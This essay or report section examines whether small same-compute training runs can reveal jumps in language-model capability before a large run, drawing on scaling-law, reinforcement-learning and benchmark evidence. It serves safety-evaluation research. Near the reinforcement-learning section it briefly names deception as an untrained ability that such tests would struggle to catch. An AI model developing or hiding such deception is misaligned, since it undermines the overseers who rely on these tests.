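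Magic then checked whether models with equal loss also solved problems equally well. It briefly trained the two largest V5 models with reinforcement learning on mathematics and tested them on 400 private competition problems. The third model, which had matched V4 Pro on code and beaten it on mathematical text, solved 31%. V4 Pro solved 65%, and the fourth V5 model solved 72%. Magic presumes that the other companies' models had orders of magnitude more compute for reinforcement learning, so this comparison cannot establish whether the third model lacked ability or only training. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also predicted the mathematical text better than V4 Pro but solved only 27% of the problems, which Magic suspects is due to weaker post-training. At the least, developers should not assume that models with equal loss will perform equally well on tasks.

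Nobody appears to have independently checked V5. Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others, verified Magic's measurements of the open models, but those are only the baseline. Magic had not released V5 when it published the figures. It also doesn't list parameter or token counts for its own runs, so outsiders cannot calculate how much compute they used. If Magic used fewer tokens per parameter than V4 Pro's 675, which would be closer to the optimum for training, part of the claimed gain comes from that choice.

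### How the test set changes the gain

Magic's results vary widely by subject. The table gives the gains Magic claims over three open models. Kimi K2 is an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Test text | Over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Over Kimi K2 | Over Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 108 | 69 |
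| Physics papers | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

Against V4 Pro alone, the gain ranges from 21 to 127. Training data explains some of this range, because a model trained on more computer science text will predict computer science papers better. Magic wants its models to write code and do AI research, and says it gave lower priority to local news, sports and facts about notable people. It measured gains in 167 domains to track these trade-offs. A developer who tested only on code could measure that gain accurately and still badly misjudge the recipe as a whole.

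Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, wrote the solutions for the test on worked solutions, and Magic kept those with correct answers. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts Kimi K3's way of writing mathematics. A model trained on similar machine-written text would have an advantage that has little to do with reasoning.

To keep training text out of the test, Magic removed test documents that shared a 96-character passage with its training data or were otherwise too similar to it. It couldn't do this for the other companies' models, but any overlap there would make V5's gain look smaller. Memorised facts are harder to exclude. In tests of medical knowledge, Nemotron predicted specific numbers and phrases suspiciously well, even after another language model had reworded the source documents.

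When the difference between two recipes is small, which one looks better can depend on the test, even when the data is the same. *Complex KDA* compares Kimi Delta Attention, a component that Moonshot uses in Kimi K3, with a modified version. The original had slightly lower loss, but neither version was consistently better on tasks.

A safety test should include text from the fields where a jump would be most dangerous and report the gain for each field separately, because an average over 167 domains could hide a very large gain in one of them.

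### How the baseline changes the gain

The choice of old recipe matters just as much. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer had a gain of 7.2 over the other architectures in their dataset, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They also cite an earlier comparison on a translation benchmark, in which a transformer needed 61 times less compute than one model from 2014. Both numbers are measures of the transformer's benefit, but against different predecessors and on different tasks.

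With an old enough baseline, progress can seem to continue after it has stopped. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same type of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more compute each time but never improving the recipe. Its gain over LSTMs still grows by about 63% a year, because the advantage over LSTMs increases with scale, while its gain over an ordinary transformer without experts stays at about 2.

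Magic's history shows the opposite problem, where a real improvement looks more alarming than it is. The company compares each of its recipes with V2, from late 2024. By its figures, V3 was 1.9 times as efficient as V2, V4 was 11 times as efficient as V3, and V5 is 24 times as efficient as V4, which makes V5 about 500 times as efficient as V2. The elevenfold improvement in V4 would probably have triggered a stopping rule based on in-house gains. But V4 was hardly a jump for the world as a whole, because it took Magic from behind the leading open models to roughly the level of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Magic rates at 24 times V2.

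Meta had a similar experience with a much larger budget. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta describes fitting a scaling law to a series of small models. It claims that its new recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, to reach the same performance. According to *Life After Llama*, the resulting model came fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking based on several benchmarks. The ranking also depends on post-training and on how much compute Meta used, but a more than tenfold gain in compute efficiency was not enough to put Meta in the lead.

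The same gain at a company already at the frontier would suggest a jump past it, because the company's old recipe is close to the best available. A rule such as "pause at a tenfold gain" therefore needs to specify a baseline. The best baseline for detecting a jump past the frontier is the frontier recipe.

V4 Pro only approximates the frontier. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports DeepSeek's estimate that it trails the frontier by three to six months. For newer recipes, Magic relies on what other companies report. Moonshot claims on its Kimi site that Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and Magic puts Muse Spark at 3.3 times Kimi K2. Dividing V5's gain of 31 over Kimi K2 on private code by these factors gives gains of 12 over Kimi K3 and 9 over Muse Spark. These figures are rough because the three companies used different tests,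 but both are far below 48.

### Who can make the comparison

A same-compute comparison against the frontier requires training a small model with the frontier recipe, which only the company that owns the recipe can do. *Life After Llama* lists Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. DeepSeek has published V4 Pro's weights and a technical report, but The Decoder notes that the report names no specific datasets. An outsider could copy much of the architecture but could not recreate the data.

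Open weights allow a developer to compare a new curve with an old finished model, as Magic did, but the new curve has to reach the old model's loss. Even with a recipe as efficient as Magic claims V5 to be, a newcomer with 10^19 FLOP would have to extend its curve across more than four orders of magnitude of compute to reach V4 Pro's loss. The line through the two smallest V5 runs was already off by a factor of two after about one order of magnitude.

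The public recipe behind Marin's Delphi models could serve as a common baseline, because the models' budgets range from below 10^19 FLOP to well above it. Suppose a frontier company measured a 20-fold gain over Delphi at 10^19 FLOP, and a newcomer measured a 60-fold gain on the same test set. The newcomer's recipe would then be three times as efficient as the frontier recipe at reaching that loss, and neither company would have to reveal its data or code to the other. An auditor would still need to confirm that both had counted their compute honestly, and the frontier company would have to agree to take part.

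## What counts as a discontinuous jump, and where past jumps came from

A compute-equivalent gain of 20 could be the kind of discontinuous jump Hillebrandt wanted to catch, depending on how much progress people already expected.

### Measuring a jump in years

A simple measure comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes a research group's search for sudden leaps in the history of technology. The group calculates how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same progress, and subtracts the time that actually passed:

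$$d = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

Here y is the score, t the date and r the yearly rate of past progress. In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention has now raised it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

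AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It reports discontinuities of more than ten years and calls those of more than 100 years large. Across 37 technological trends, it found ten large ones that clearly broke with an established trend, and five smaller ones. One purpose of the work, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, was to inform expectations about AI. The group deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the count isn't a base rate.

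Choosing r is the hard part. AI Impacts assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly show something else. It keeps the old trend after one leap and starts a new, faster one only after two in a row. It also distinguishes between points that clearly depart from a trend and points that merely miss a line through sparse or scattered data. It doesn't calculate a discontinuity from fewer than two earlier points, so a developer with only one earlier recipe has to use a trend from the rest of the field.

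The growth rates given earlier can supply one: about fivefold a year for frontier training compute, and 2.8-fold a year for better recipes, from Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 14-fold a year in *effective compute*, the physical compute times the gain from better recipes. If a developer uses a recipe with gain f at the same compute as the last frontier model, Δt years after it, then

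$$d \approx \frac{\ln f}{\ln 14} - \Delta t$$

Six months after the last frontier model, a fourfold gain is on trend. A hundredfold gain is a jump of about 15 months, and a thousandfold gain is a jump of about 25 months. A recipe would need roughly a trillionfold gain to reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. That threshold suits ships and cotton gins, but a useful threshold for language models would have to be measured in months.

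### How the axis changes the verdict

These calculations use calendar time as the horizontal axis. Whether a model looks like a jump can change if the axis is training compute or effective compute instead.

Chinchilla is a good example. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI puts Gopher at 104 and Chinchilla, which used the same training compute, at 111. Plotted against compute, that is a vertical jump of seven points. Plotted against time, Chinchilla did not advance the frontier at all, because GPT-3.5 had reached 119 two weeks earlier. Plotted against effective compute, Chinchilla sits further to the right than Gopher as well as higher up, so its better score is no surprise. (The example is only an illustration, since Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from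 before 2023 are very uncertain.)

AI Impacts considered a similar adjustment for programs that play the board game Go. One of its research ideas, quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, was to check whether these programs had caused a jump in playing strength "adjusted for hardware". A program that won only because it ran on more chips would count as a jump over time, but not after this adjustment.

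For safety, calendar time matters most, because governments and people who defend computer systems need time to prepare for new abilities. But a developer can measure a jump at equal compute before the large run starts and convert it to months with the formula above. Effective compute is useful for explaining progress, but it would be a poor way to detect jumps. By definition, it counts a better recipe as extra compute, so even a thousandfold gain would look like movement along the old curve.

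### Jumps between recipes and jumps within one recipe

The same-compute comparison measures a jump between recipes, where the new recipe does much better than the old one with equal compute. A 10^19 FLOP run can show such a jump directly, at least for that budget.

A jump *within a recipe* occurs when making the model larger improves it much more than previous increases in size did. A small run cannot show this jump. The developer can only fit a curve to several small runs and extend it, and a smooth curve will not predict a sudden change. The best-known candidates are abilities that appear abruptly with scale, which a later section covers.

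If two recipes perform equally well at 10^19 FLOP, the developer knows there is no jump between them at that size, but one could still perform far better than the other at 10^24 FLOP.

### Whether new ideas arrive gradually

People debating AI takeoff, the period in which AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, have long disagreed about how often jumps between recipes reach the frontier. One side argues that a research insight rarely causes a direct jump, because researchers try new ideas at small scale first. The early versions are weak, and researchers give them more and more resources until they overtake the old method. There was a period of scaling up between the LSTM networks of 2018 and GPT-2, although GPT-2 looks like a leap from a distance.

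A company can scale up an idea much faster than frontier training compute grows. At fivefold growth a year, it would take about nine years for frontier compute to go from 10^19 FLOP to the amount used to train GPT-4. A company that already owns enough chips for a full-size run can make the same increase in one step, in the months that the run takes.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. Companies could increase it this quickly because they started from a low level. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. At that share, a company could increase reinforcement-learning compute more than 25-fold before it matched the compute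 for one pretraining run.

o3 scored only 4.5 points more than o1 on Epoch AI's index, which is about four months of progress at the trend of the time. In this case progress was gradual even though compute was scaled up very fast, probably because each further tenfold increase in compute brings only a limited improvement.

The argument for gradual progress also depends on who can see the early versions. A new method may improve steadily over a dozen runs inside a company, while outsiders see only one release that is far better than the last. Even the company can be surprised if nobody there treats a small early result as a warning.

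Participants in the takeoff debates also discussed what a company would do if an alarm went off halfway through scaling up a promising algorithm. One hopeful answer was that it would switch the system off and look for a fix, because its staff would remember how much money an earlier AI failure had cost. Without that memory, the company would have less reason to stop.

### Jumps in the Epoch Capabilities Index

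The index shows how large past jumps were. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. The table applies AI Impacts' formula to the five largest steps between successive record holders after GPT-3.5, using scores from an edition of the index that runs to December 2025. A negative number means the new model was behind the trend.

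| New record holder | Previous one | Points gained | Days between them | Jump at 8 points a year (months) | Jump at 15 points a year (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 7.2 | 364 | −1.2 | −6.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | 4.0 | 11 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| o1-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.1 | 111 | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| o1 | o1-mini | 5.9 | 96 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Pro | 3.7 | 42 | 4.1 | 1.6 |

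None of these jumps amounts to half a year. GPT-4 gained the most points but came a year after GPT-3.5, so it was slightly behind the trend. GPT-3.5 would count as a jump of almost a year over Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, but the 90% interval for that model's score is 33 points wide.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 tie for the largest jump at 8 points a year, but the case for o1 is much stronger. Gemini 1.5 Pro's interval overlaps with GPT-4o's, and the frontier had hardly moved in the year after GPT-4. Measured from GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro was more than four months behind the old trend, so it was partly catching up. On the same measure, o1 was almost four months ahead. It is also the only model in the table whose whole interval (139.9 to 143.8) is above its predecessor's (130.8 to 138.0).

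Small choices can change the size of a step considerably. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 135.2, which is 2.9 points above the previous record in this edition, Gemini 1.5 Pro's 132.3. Measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, the step would be 5.2 points, which is large.

Another sign of a jump is how long a model stays in the lead. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led for about a year and o1 for a little over three months, the second-longest lead. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. By this standard GPT-4 was the biggest jump, but it was on trend when it came out, and its lead lasted because its rivals took a long time to match it.

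The o1 models were the first *reasoning models*, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since their introduction, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. The faster rate of improvement has therefore mattered more than any single jump. Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration in other measures, including the research organisation METR's measure of how long a task AI models can complete. Growth in that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024.

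The evidence that reasoning caused the acceleration is circumstantial. Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Its best estimate of when the acceleration began is April 2024, five months before the first o1 models came out. Companies may also have put less effort into non-reasoning models since then. Still, o1 is the clearest jump in the index, and reinforcement learning is the most obvious new element in its training.

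### Why a small pretraining run misses these gains

Hillebrandt's test, applied to pretraining, would probably not have predicted o1's jump, because the new ingredient came after pretraining. Qwen3 is a more direct example of the problem. Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter model, in April and July 2025. The later one, which has "Thinking" in its name, scored 145.3 on the index, 5.9 points more than the earlier one. If both came from the same pretraining run, as their names and sizes suggest, a small run with that pretraining recipe would have given the same result for both.

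A base model's scores understate its capability more on some tasks than on others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at each pretraining budget. Base models were already close to that level on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on difficult mathematics and instruction following. For a pretraining budget of 10^24 FLOP, the estimated level was 54% in mathematics and 83% in instruction following.

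The same analysis fits these levels to models from one period and checks them against models from the next. The fitted levels held up well for four of the six benchmarks, but in mathematics later models kept doing better with the same pretraining compute. According to the paper, a new class of recipe could raise the attainable level further. A developer who watched only pretraining would miss that improvement.

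Adding reinforcement learning to the 10^19 FLOP model does not solve the problem, because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from its successes. In a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer i gets a reward r, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm then calculates by how much each answer beats the average of its group of G answers:

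$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If all the answers in a group are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts gets at least one right answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16, so the work on the other 98.4% is wasted.

Longer reasoning and tools raise the same difficulty. Khatri and colleagues found that letting a model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a better final result. A small model trained only on passages of 2,048 tokens can't make good use of so many tokens. It is also unlikely to be able to operate a computer or fix a large program, so testing it doesn't show what a capable model would do with such tools.

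### Predicting large reinforcement-learning runs

A developer could instead run a small test of reinforcement learning itself. This works only if the start of a run, or a run with a smaller model, predicts the result of a large run.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question. They describe the share of problems that a model solves after reinforcement-learning compute C as an S-shaped curve:

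$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

The model starts at R₀, makes half of its total gain by C_mid, and approaches a ceiling A. B determines how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely matched the results up to 100,000 when extended. With a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours held up to 45,000. Three separate runs with the same recipe suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling. The best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61.

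These are good predictions over a short distance. Compute grew by a factor of two or three, the model stayed the same, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues also left out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because including them made the fits less stable.

They also warn that a method that does better with little compute can do worse with more. Small batches, for example, did better early on but reached a lower ceiling. They could still identify the better method by comparing the ceilings of fitted curves instead of current scores. The ceilings differed a lot between methods. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised one recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

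The order of training runs by score does not always change during training. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained a model to operate a computer, using about 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 practice tasks, and the three runs kept the same order throughout. Anyone choosing by early scores would have picked the best dataset.

It is less clear how well the curves work outside the training subject. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, and in a second run on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The curves predicted results reliably for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less reliably for coding and planning.

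Cheng and colleagues also compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two were often almost indistinguishable within the first 200 steps. After that, the run on mathematics followed the simpler curve more closely, while the mixed run levelled off and the simpler curve overestimated its performance. A developer who has seen only the early steps cannot tell which of these will happen, and the difference is important for a safety test.

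The effects of training also depend on the base model. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems, both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Abilities that nobody trained for, such as deception, would matter most in a safety test, and these are the hardest to predict from a model's progress in the subject it was trained on.

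Predicting how large models will behave from small ones is a separate problem. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) tested a new reinforcement-learning method on models of four sizes. The method clearly raised the chance of finding a right answer in several attempts for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Results were mixed for those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, with gains on two benchmarks and slight losses on two others. A developer who tested the method only on a small model could have dismissed it. Even the two smaller models are at least twice the size of the 290-million-parameter model that 10^19 FLOP is enough to train.

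Results from games are more encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) accurately predicted performance in two video-game environments for runs with up to 100 times more compute. But in one of them, Craftax, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute. The programs were also not language models, and they learned the games without first being trained on internet text.

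A chess study comes closer to Hillebrandt's proposal. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) put small language models through all the usual stages of training. They pretrained the models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, and pretraining used between 6.5 × 10^16 and 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, a range that includes Hillebrandt's figure.

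Pretraining loss predicted how the models ranked after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 after 10^16 FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 after 10^20. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster. Starting reinforcement learning from a weakly pretrained model had little benefit, even though it left more compute for reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematical text.

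So a small run can include useful reinforcement learning if the subject is narrow enough for a small model to succeed sometimes. A developer could use chess or simple arithmetic to check whether a new pretraining recipe makes reinforcement learning more effective. However, the chess experiments used the same kind of reinforcement learning on every model, so they only show how a better base model changes the outcome. The gain from o1 probably came from a new way of training after pretraining, which those experiments didn't test.

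To detect a jump caused by a new reinforcement-learning method, a developer would do better to start with an existing strong model. They could train one copy with the old method and one with the new, using the same compute for each, and compare the fitted curves. This takes far more than 10^19 FLOP. Generating an answer and training on it takes about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, so 10^19 FLOP is enough for about 16,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each from a model with 8 billion parameters. That is about 20 steps at the batch size Khatri and colleagues normally used, and they measured progress only every 100 steps.

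Their first comparisons of methods took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each. That would cost roughly $7,000 to $12,000 at the H100 prices given earlier, although they used newer and more expensive chips. The cost is still small for an AI company. But a strong model trained with a much better method could become dangerous during the test, a risk that hardly exists for a model trained with 10^19 FLOP.

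## Whether a gain from better algorithms holds at larger scale

A same-compute comparison at 10^19 FLOP measures a recipe's gain only at that scale, but the developer wants to know the gain in the planned run, which may use a million times as much compute. Some algorithmic gains stay the same as compute increases, while others grow or shrink, and a single small comparison cannot show which will happen.

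### The gain as a function of compute

Suppose that both recipes have the same floor E, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, and that the rest of the loss falls as a power of compute:

$$L_{\text{old}}(C) = E + A\,C^{-a}, \qquad L_{\text{new}}(C) = E + B\,C^{-b}$$

The gain f(C) is the factor by which the new recipe cuts the old recipe's compute C at equal loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

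$$B\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-b} = A\,C^{-a}$$

and solving for f gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1 - a/b}$$

If a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every size. If b is larger, the gain grows with compute. If b is smaller, the gain shrinks, and at some size the new recipe becomes worse than the old one.

Even a small difference between the exponents a and b can change the gain substantially over a wide range of compute. If b is 5% larger than a, the gain roughly doubles between 10^19 and 10^25 FLOP. If b is 40% larger, the gain grows about fiftyfold. A comparison at one compute budget can't distinguish these cases, so the developer needs comparisons at several budgets to estimate the trend.

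### Untied-Grow, a gain that grows slowly

Researchers have generally assumed that a better architecture lowers the whole loss curve without making it steeper. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) presents a counterexample, Untied-Grow, a transformer that gets deeper during training. It starts with an opening group of layers, two middle groups and a closing group. Between half and four-fifths of the way through training, the training code copies the two middle groups to make four, and the copies then learn separately. The idea is that a network learns simple patterns first and cannot yet use all its depth, so running every layer from the start wastes compute.

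On FineWeb, a collection of web text, Untied-Grow had a gain of 1.30 over a standard transformer at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55 at 10^20. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a more educational selection, and fitted curves that give a gain of 1.6 at 10^20 FLOP, 1.8 at 1.23 × 10^21 and 2.7 at 10^25. From 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP, the gain rises by an average of about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. Extending this trend down to 10^19 FLOP gives a gain of about 1.4, as does interpolating between the two FineWeb results.

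A test at 10^19 FLOP would therefore show about half the gain expected at full size. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as in the previous section, a gain of 1.4 equals about a month and a half of progress, and a gain of 2.7 about four and a half months. Neither is a large jump, so in this case the error would probably not change the decision whether to stop.

The figure for 10^25 FLOP is a long extrapolation. Chen and colleagues checked the fitted curve by training a 7.4-billion-parameter Untied-Grow model with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. That is a good forecast, but on a loss of about 2.5, an error of 0.03 could correspond to roughly a quarter of the compute. They trained only the new design at this size, so the gain of 1.8 still depends on a prediction for the standard transformer. A 10^25 FLOP run would also use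 about 8,000 times as much compute as this test.

The model also matched an estimated benchmark score for the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with almost 20 times less compute. This comparison doesn't isolate the gain from Untied-Grow, because the models trained on different data and GPT-3 is from 2020.

The gains from individual parts of Untied-Grow change differently with scale. Between groups of layers, the design rescales the signal and adds back the output of the opening group. Applied alone to a standard transformer, this change gave a gain of 1.12 at 10^18 FLOP and 1.25 at 10^20. Making the standard transformer deeper gave a steady gain of about 1.08, so the two changes look almost equally useful at 10^18 FLOP even though only the first becomes more useful with scale.

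Detecting such a slow trend requires precise measurements. Suppose the developer measures the gain at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, and each measurement could be off by a quarter, which is the effect of a 1% error in loss in the example two sections ago. If the errors go in opposite directions, extending the line to 10^25 FLOP gives a result wrong by a factor of almost four, so a gain that stays at 1.4 could be projected to exceed 5.

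### Large improvements that look small in small models

Untied-Grow's exponent is only slightly better than the standard transformer's. The transformer had a much larger advantage over the LSTM, the network it replaced, and Gundlach and colleagues measured how that advantage changes with compute.

Researchers looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues by changing one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model represents word order. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Improvements they did not test, such as better data and mixture-of-experts designs, added less than another tenfold, according to estimates from other research.

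They then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuned the learning rate separately for each type, and fitted a power law to each. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. With these exponents, the gain in the formula for f(C) almost doubles for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

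Most changes had little effect on the scaling exponent, so their gains did not depend much on scale. A transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for a modern one, and replacing the AdamW optimizer with an older method also made little difference. But two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct for 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and the move from the 2020 scaling laws to those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

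The reconstructed total is a 3,360-fold gain, still 6.5 times less than 22,000. It is very uncertain because it extrapolates from tiny models to a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the LSTM's and transformer's measured performance at 10^16 FLOP is held fixed, a 25% smaller gap between the exponents lowers the total to 485, and a 25% larger gap raises it to 35,860.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a transformative idea may look modest in a small model, and that some ideas could even make small models worse but large ones better. Small runs could therefore miss some jumps, but the two historical examples have different implications for a test at 10^19 FLOP.

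Such a test would easily have detected the gain from the transformer. The fitted curves give a gain of roughly 50-fold at an LSTM budget of 10^19 FLOP. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar estimate of 20- to 50-fold from the translation results in the original transformer paper. In one of those comparisons, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as an older model trained with 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP.

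But 10^19 FLOP was a substantial budget in 2017, when all the models in the transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19. Hillebrandt's run uses about a millionth of the compute of a frontier run today, and a millionth of the 2017 budget would be 4 × 10^13 FLOP. The fitted curves give a gain of only about 1.5 there. That figure is hardly reliable so far below the smallest budget in the fit, but the gain is clearly smaller at smaller budgets. If a new architecture had the same exponent advantage over today's transformer, and a gain of 1.5 at 10^19 FLOP, its gain at 10^25 would be about 70. Judging by the small run, the new architecture would be two months ahead, but at full size it would be about 19 months ahead.

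### Chinchilla at 10^19 FLOP

The test works less well for the switch from the 2020 scaling laws to those of Hoffmann and colleagues, which favour smaller models and more text. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from this switch, assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted loss is correct. The table gives the results for three budgets.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the 2020 rule | Parameters under the 2022 rule | Gain from switching |
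|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 270 million | 230 million | 1.01 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion | 5.8 billion | 3.7 |
| 10^25 | 6.4 trillion | 120 billion | about 46 |

At 10^19 FLOP, the 2020 rule and the Chinchilla rule recommend almost the same model, so comparing them at that scale would not show which is better. At 10^25 FLOP, a developer who followed the 2020 rule would train a model more than 50 times too large on far too little text. Hillebrandt's test would have missed the Chinchilla result, one of the clearest surprises in the history of language models.

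The exponents of the loss curves don't explain this gain, because the two rules give the same value at one model size and increasingly different values at larger sizes. Other settings that change with model size can cause the same problem. A developer should therefore check what the new recipe prescribes for the full-size run and test that rule at several sizes. In this example, runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would have started to show the difference.

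### Ideas that need scale, and ideas found without it

Sanderson and colleagues divide algorithmic advances into two kinds. A *compute-independent* advance brings similar gains at low and high compute. A *compute-dependent* advance helps a lot at high compute but helps little, or makes the model worse, at low compute. They class layer normalization and rotary embeddings (a way of representing word order) as compute-independent, and the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention as compute-dependent.

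They tested some of these advances on nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, in two sizes. The compute-independent advances gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and left the larger one roughly level with the baseline. This difference between the sizes fits their theory, but the experiment does not establish how much the compute-dependent advances help large models, because both sizes were small and neither showed a clear benefit.

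Sparse attention shows why such a result is plausible, because it saves the most compute on very long text. Sanderson and colleagues cite research in which, for passages of around 32,000 tokens, using more of the text was a better way to improve results than using a larger model with sparser attention. In a small run that processes 2,048 tokens at a time, sparse attention saves little compute and may lose useful information.

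It is less clear whether the gain from mixture-of-experts models depends on scale. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 7 and expect the greatest benefit above 10^23 FLOP, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2. Chen and colleagues cite scaling laws that predict an advantage that grows with scale. Researchers still disagree about this design even though most of the industry has adopted it, so a developer will find it hard to tell whether the gain from a new idea depends on scale before testing it at scale.

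Researchers have discovered many useful ideas with little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The total was 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for the AdamW optimizer paper and 9 × 10^18 for the paper that brought byte-pair encoding, a method of cutting text into tokens, to language models. A compute cap at the level used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations.

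These totals cover all the experiments in a paper, so individual runs were often smaller than Hillebrandt's. The benefit of many successful ideas was therefore visible in small models, which is encouraging for the test. But Barnett counts only innovations that were used in large models, so his list would omit an idea that looked bad in a small model and that nobody tried again. He also leaves out most of the later work that showed whether an idea still helped at scale, and notes that such work can take much more compute than the original research.

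Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no training compute. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same calculations, or ways of spreading a model over many chips. They don't change the loss at an equal number of FLOP, so a same-compute comparison gives a gain of exactly 1. But they let a developer do more FLOP with the same chips in the same time. A test with a fixed FLOP budget cannot detect this progress, so the developer has to account for it separately when planning the full-size run.

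The total compute used in experiments has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. Barnett calculates that the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028 if the trend continued. New ideas may not need that much compute, though, since researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments. Barnett suggests that they would use compute more sparingly if they had less.

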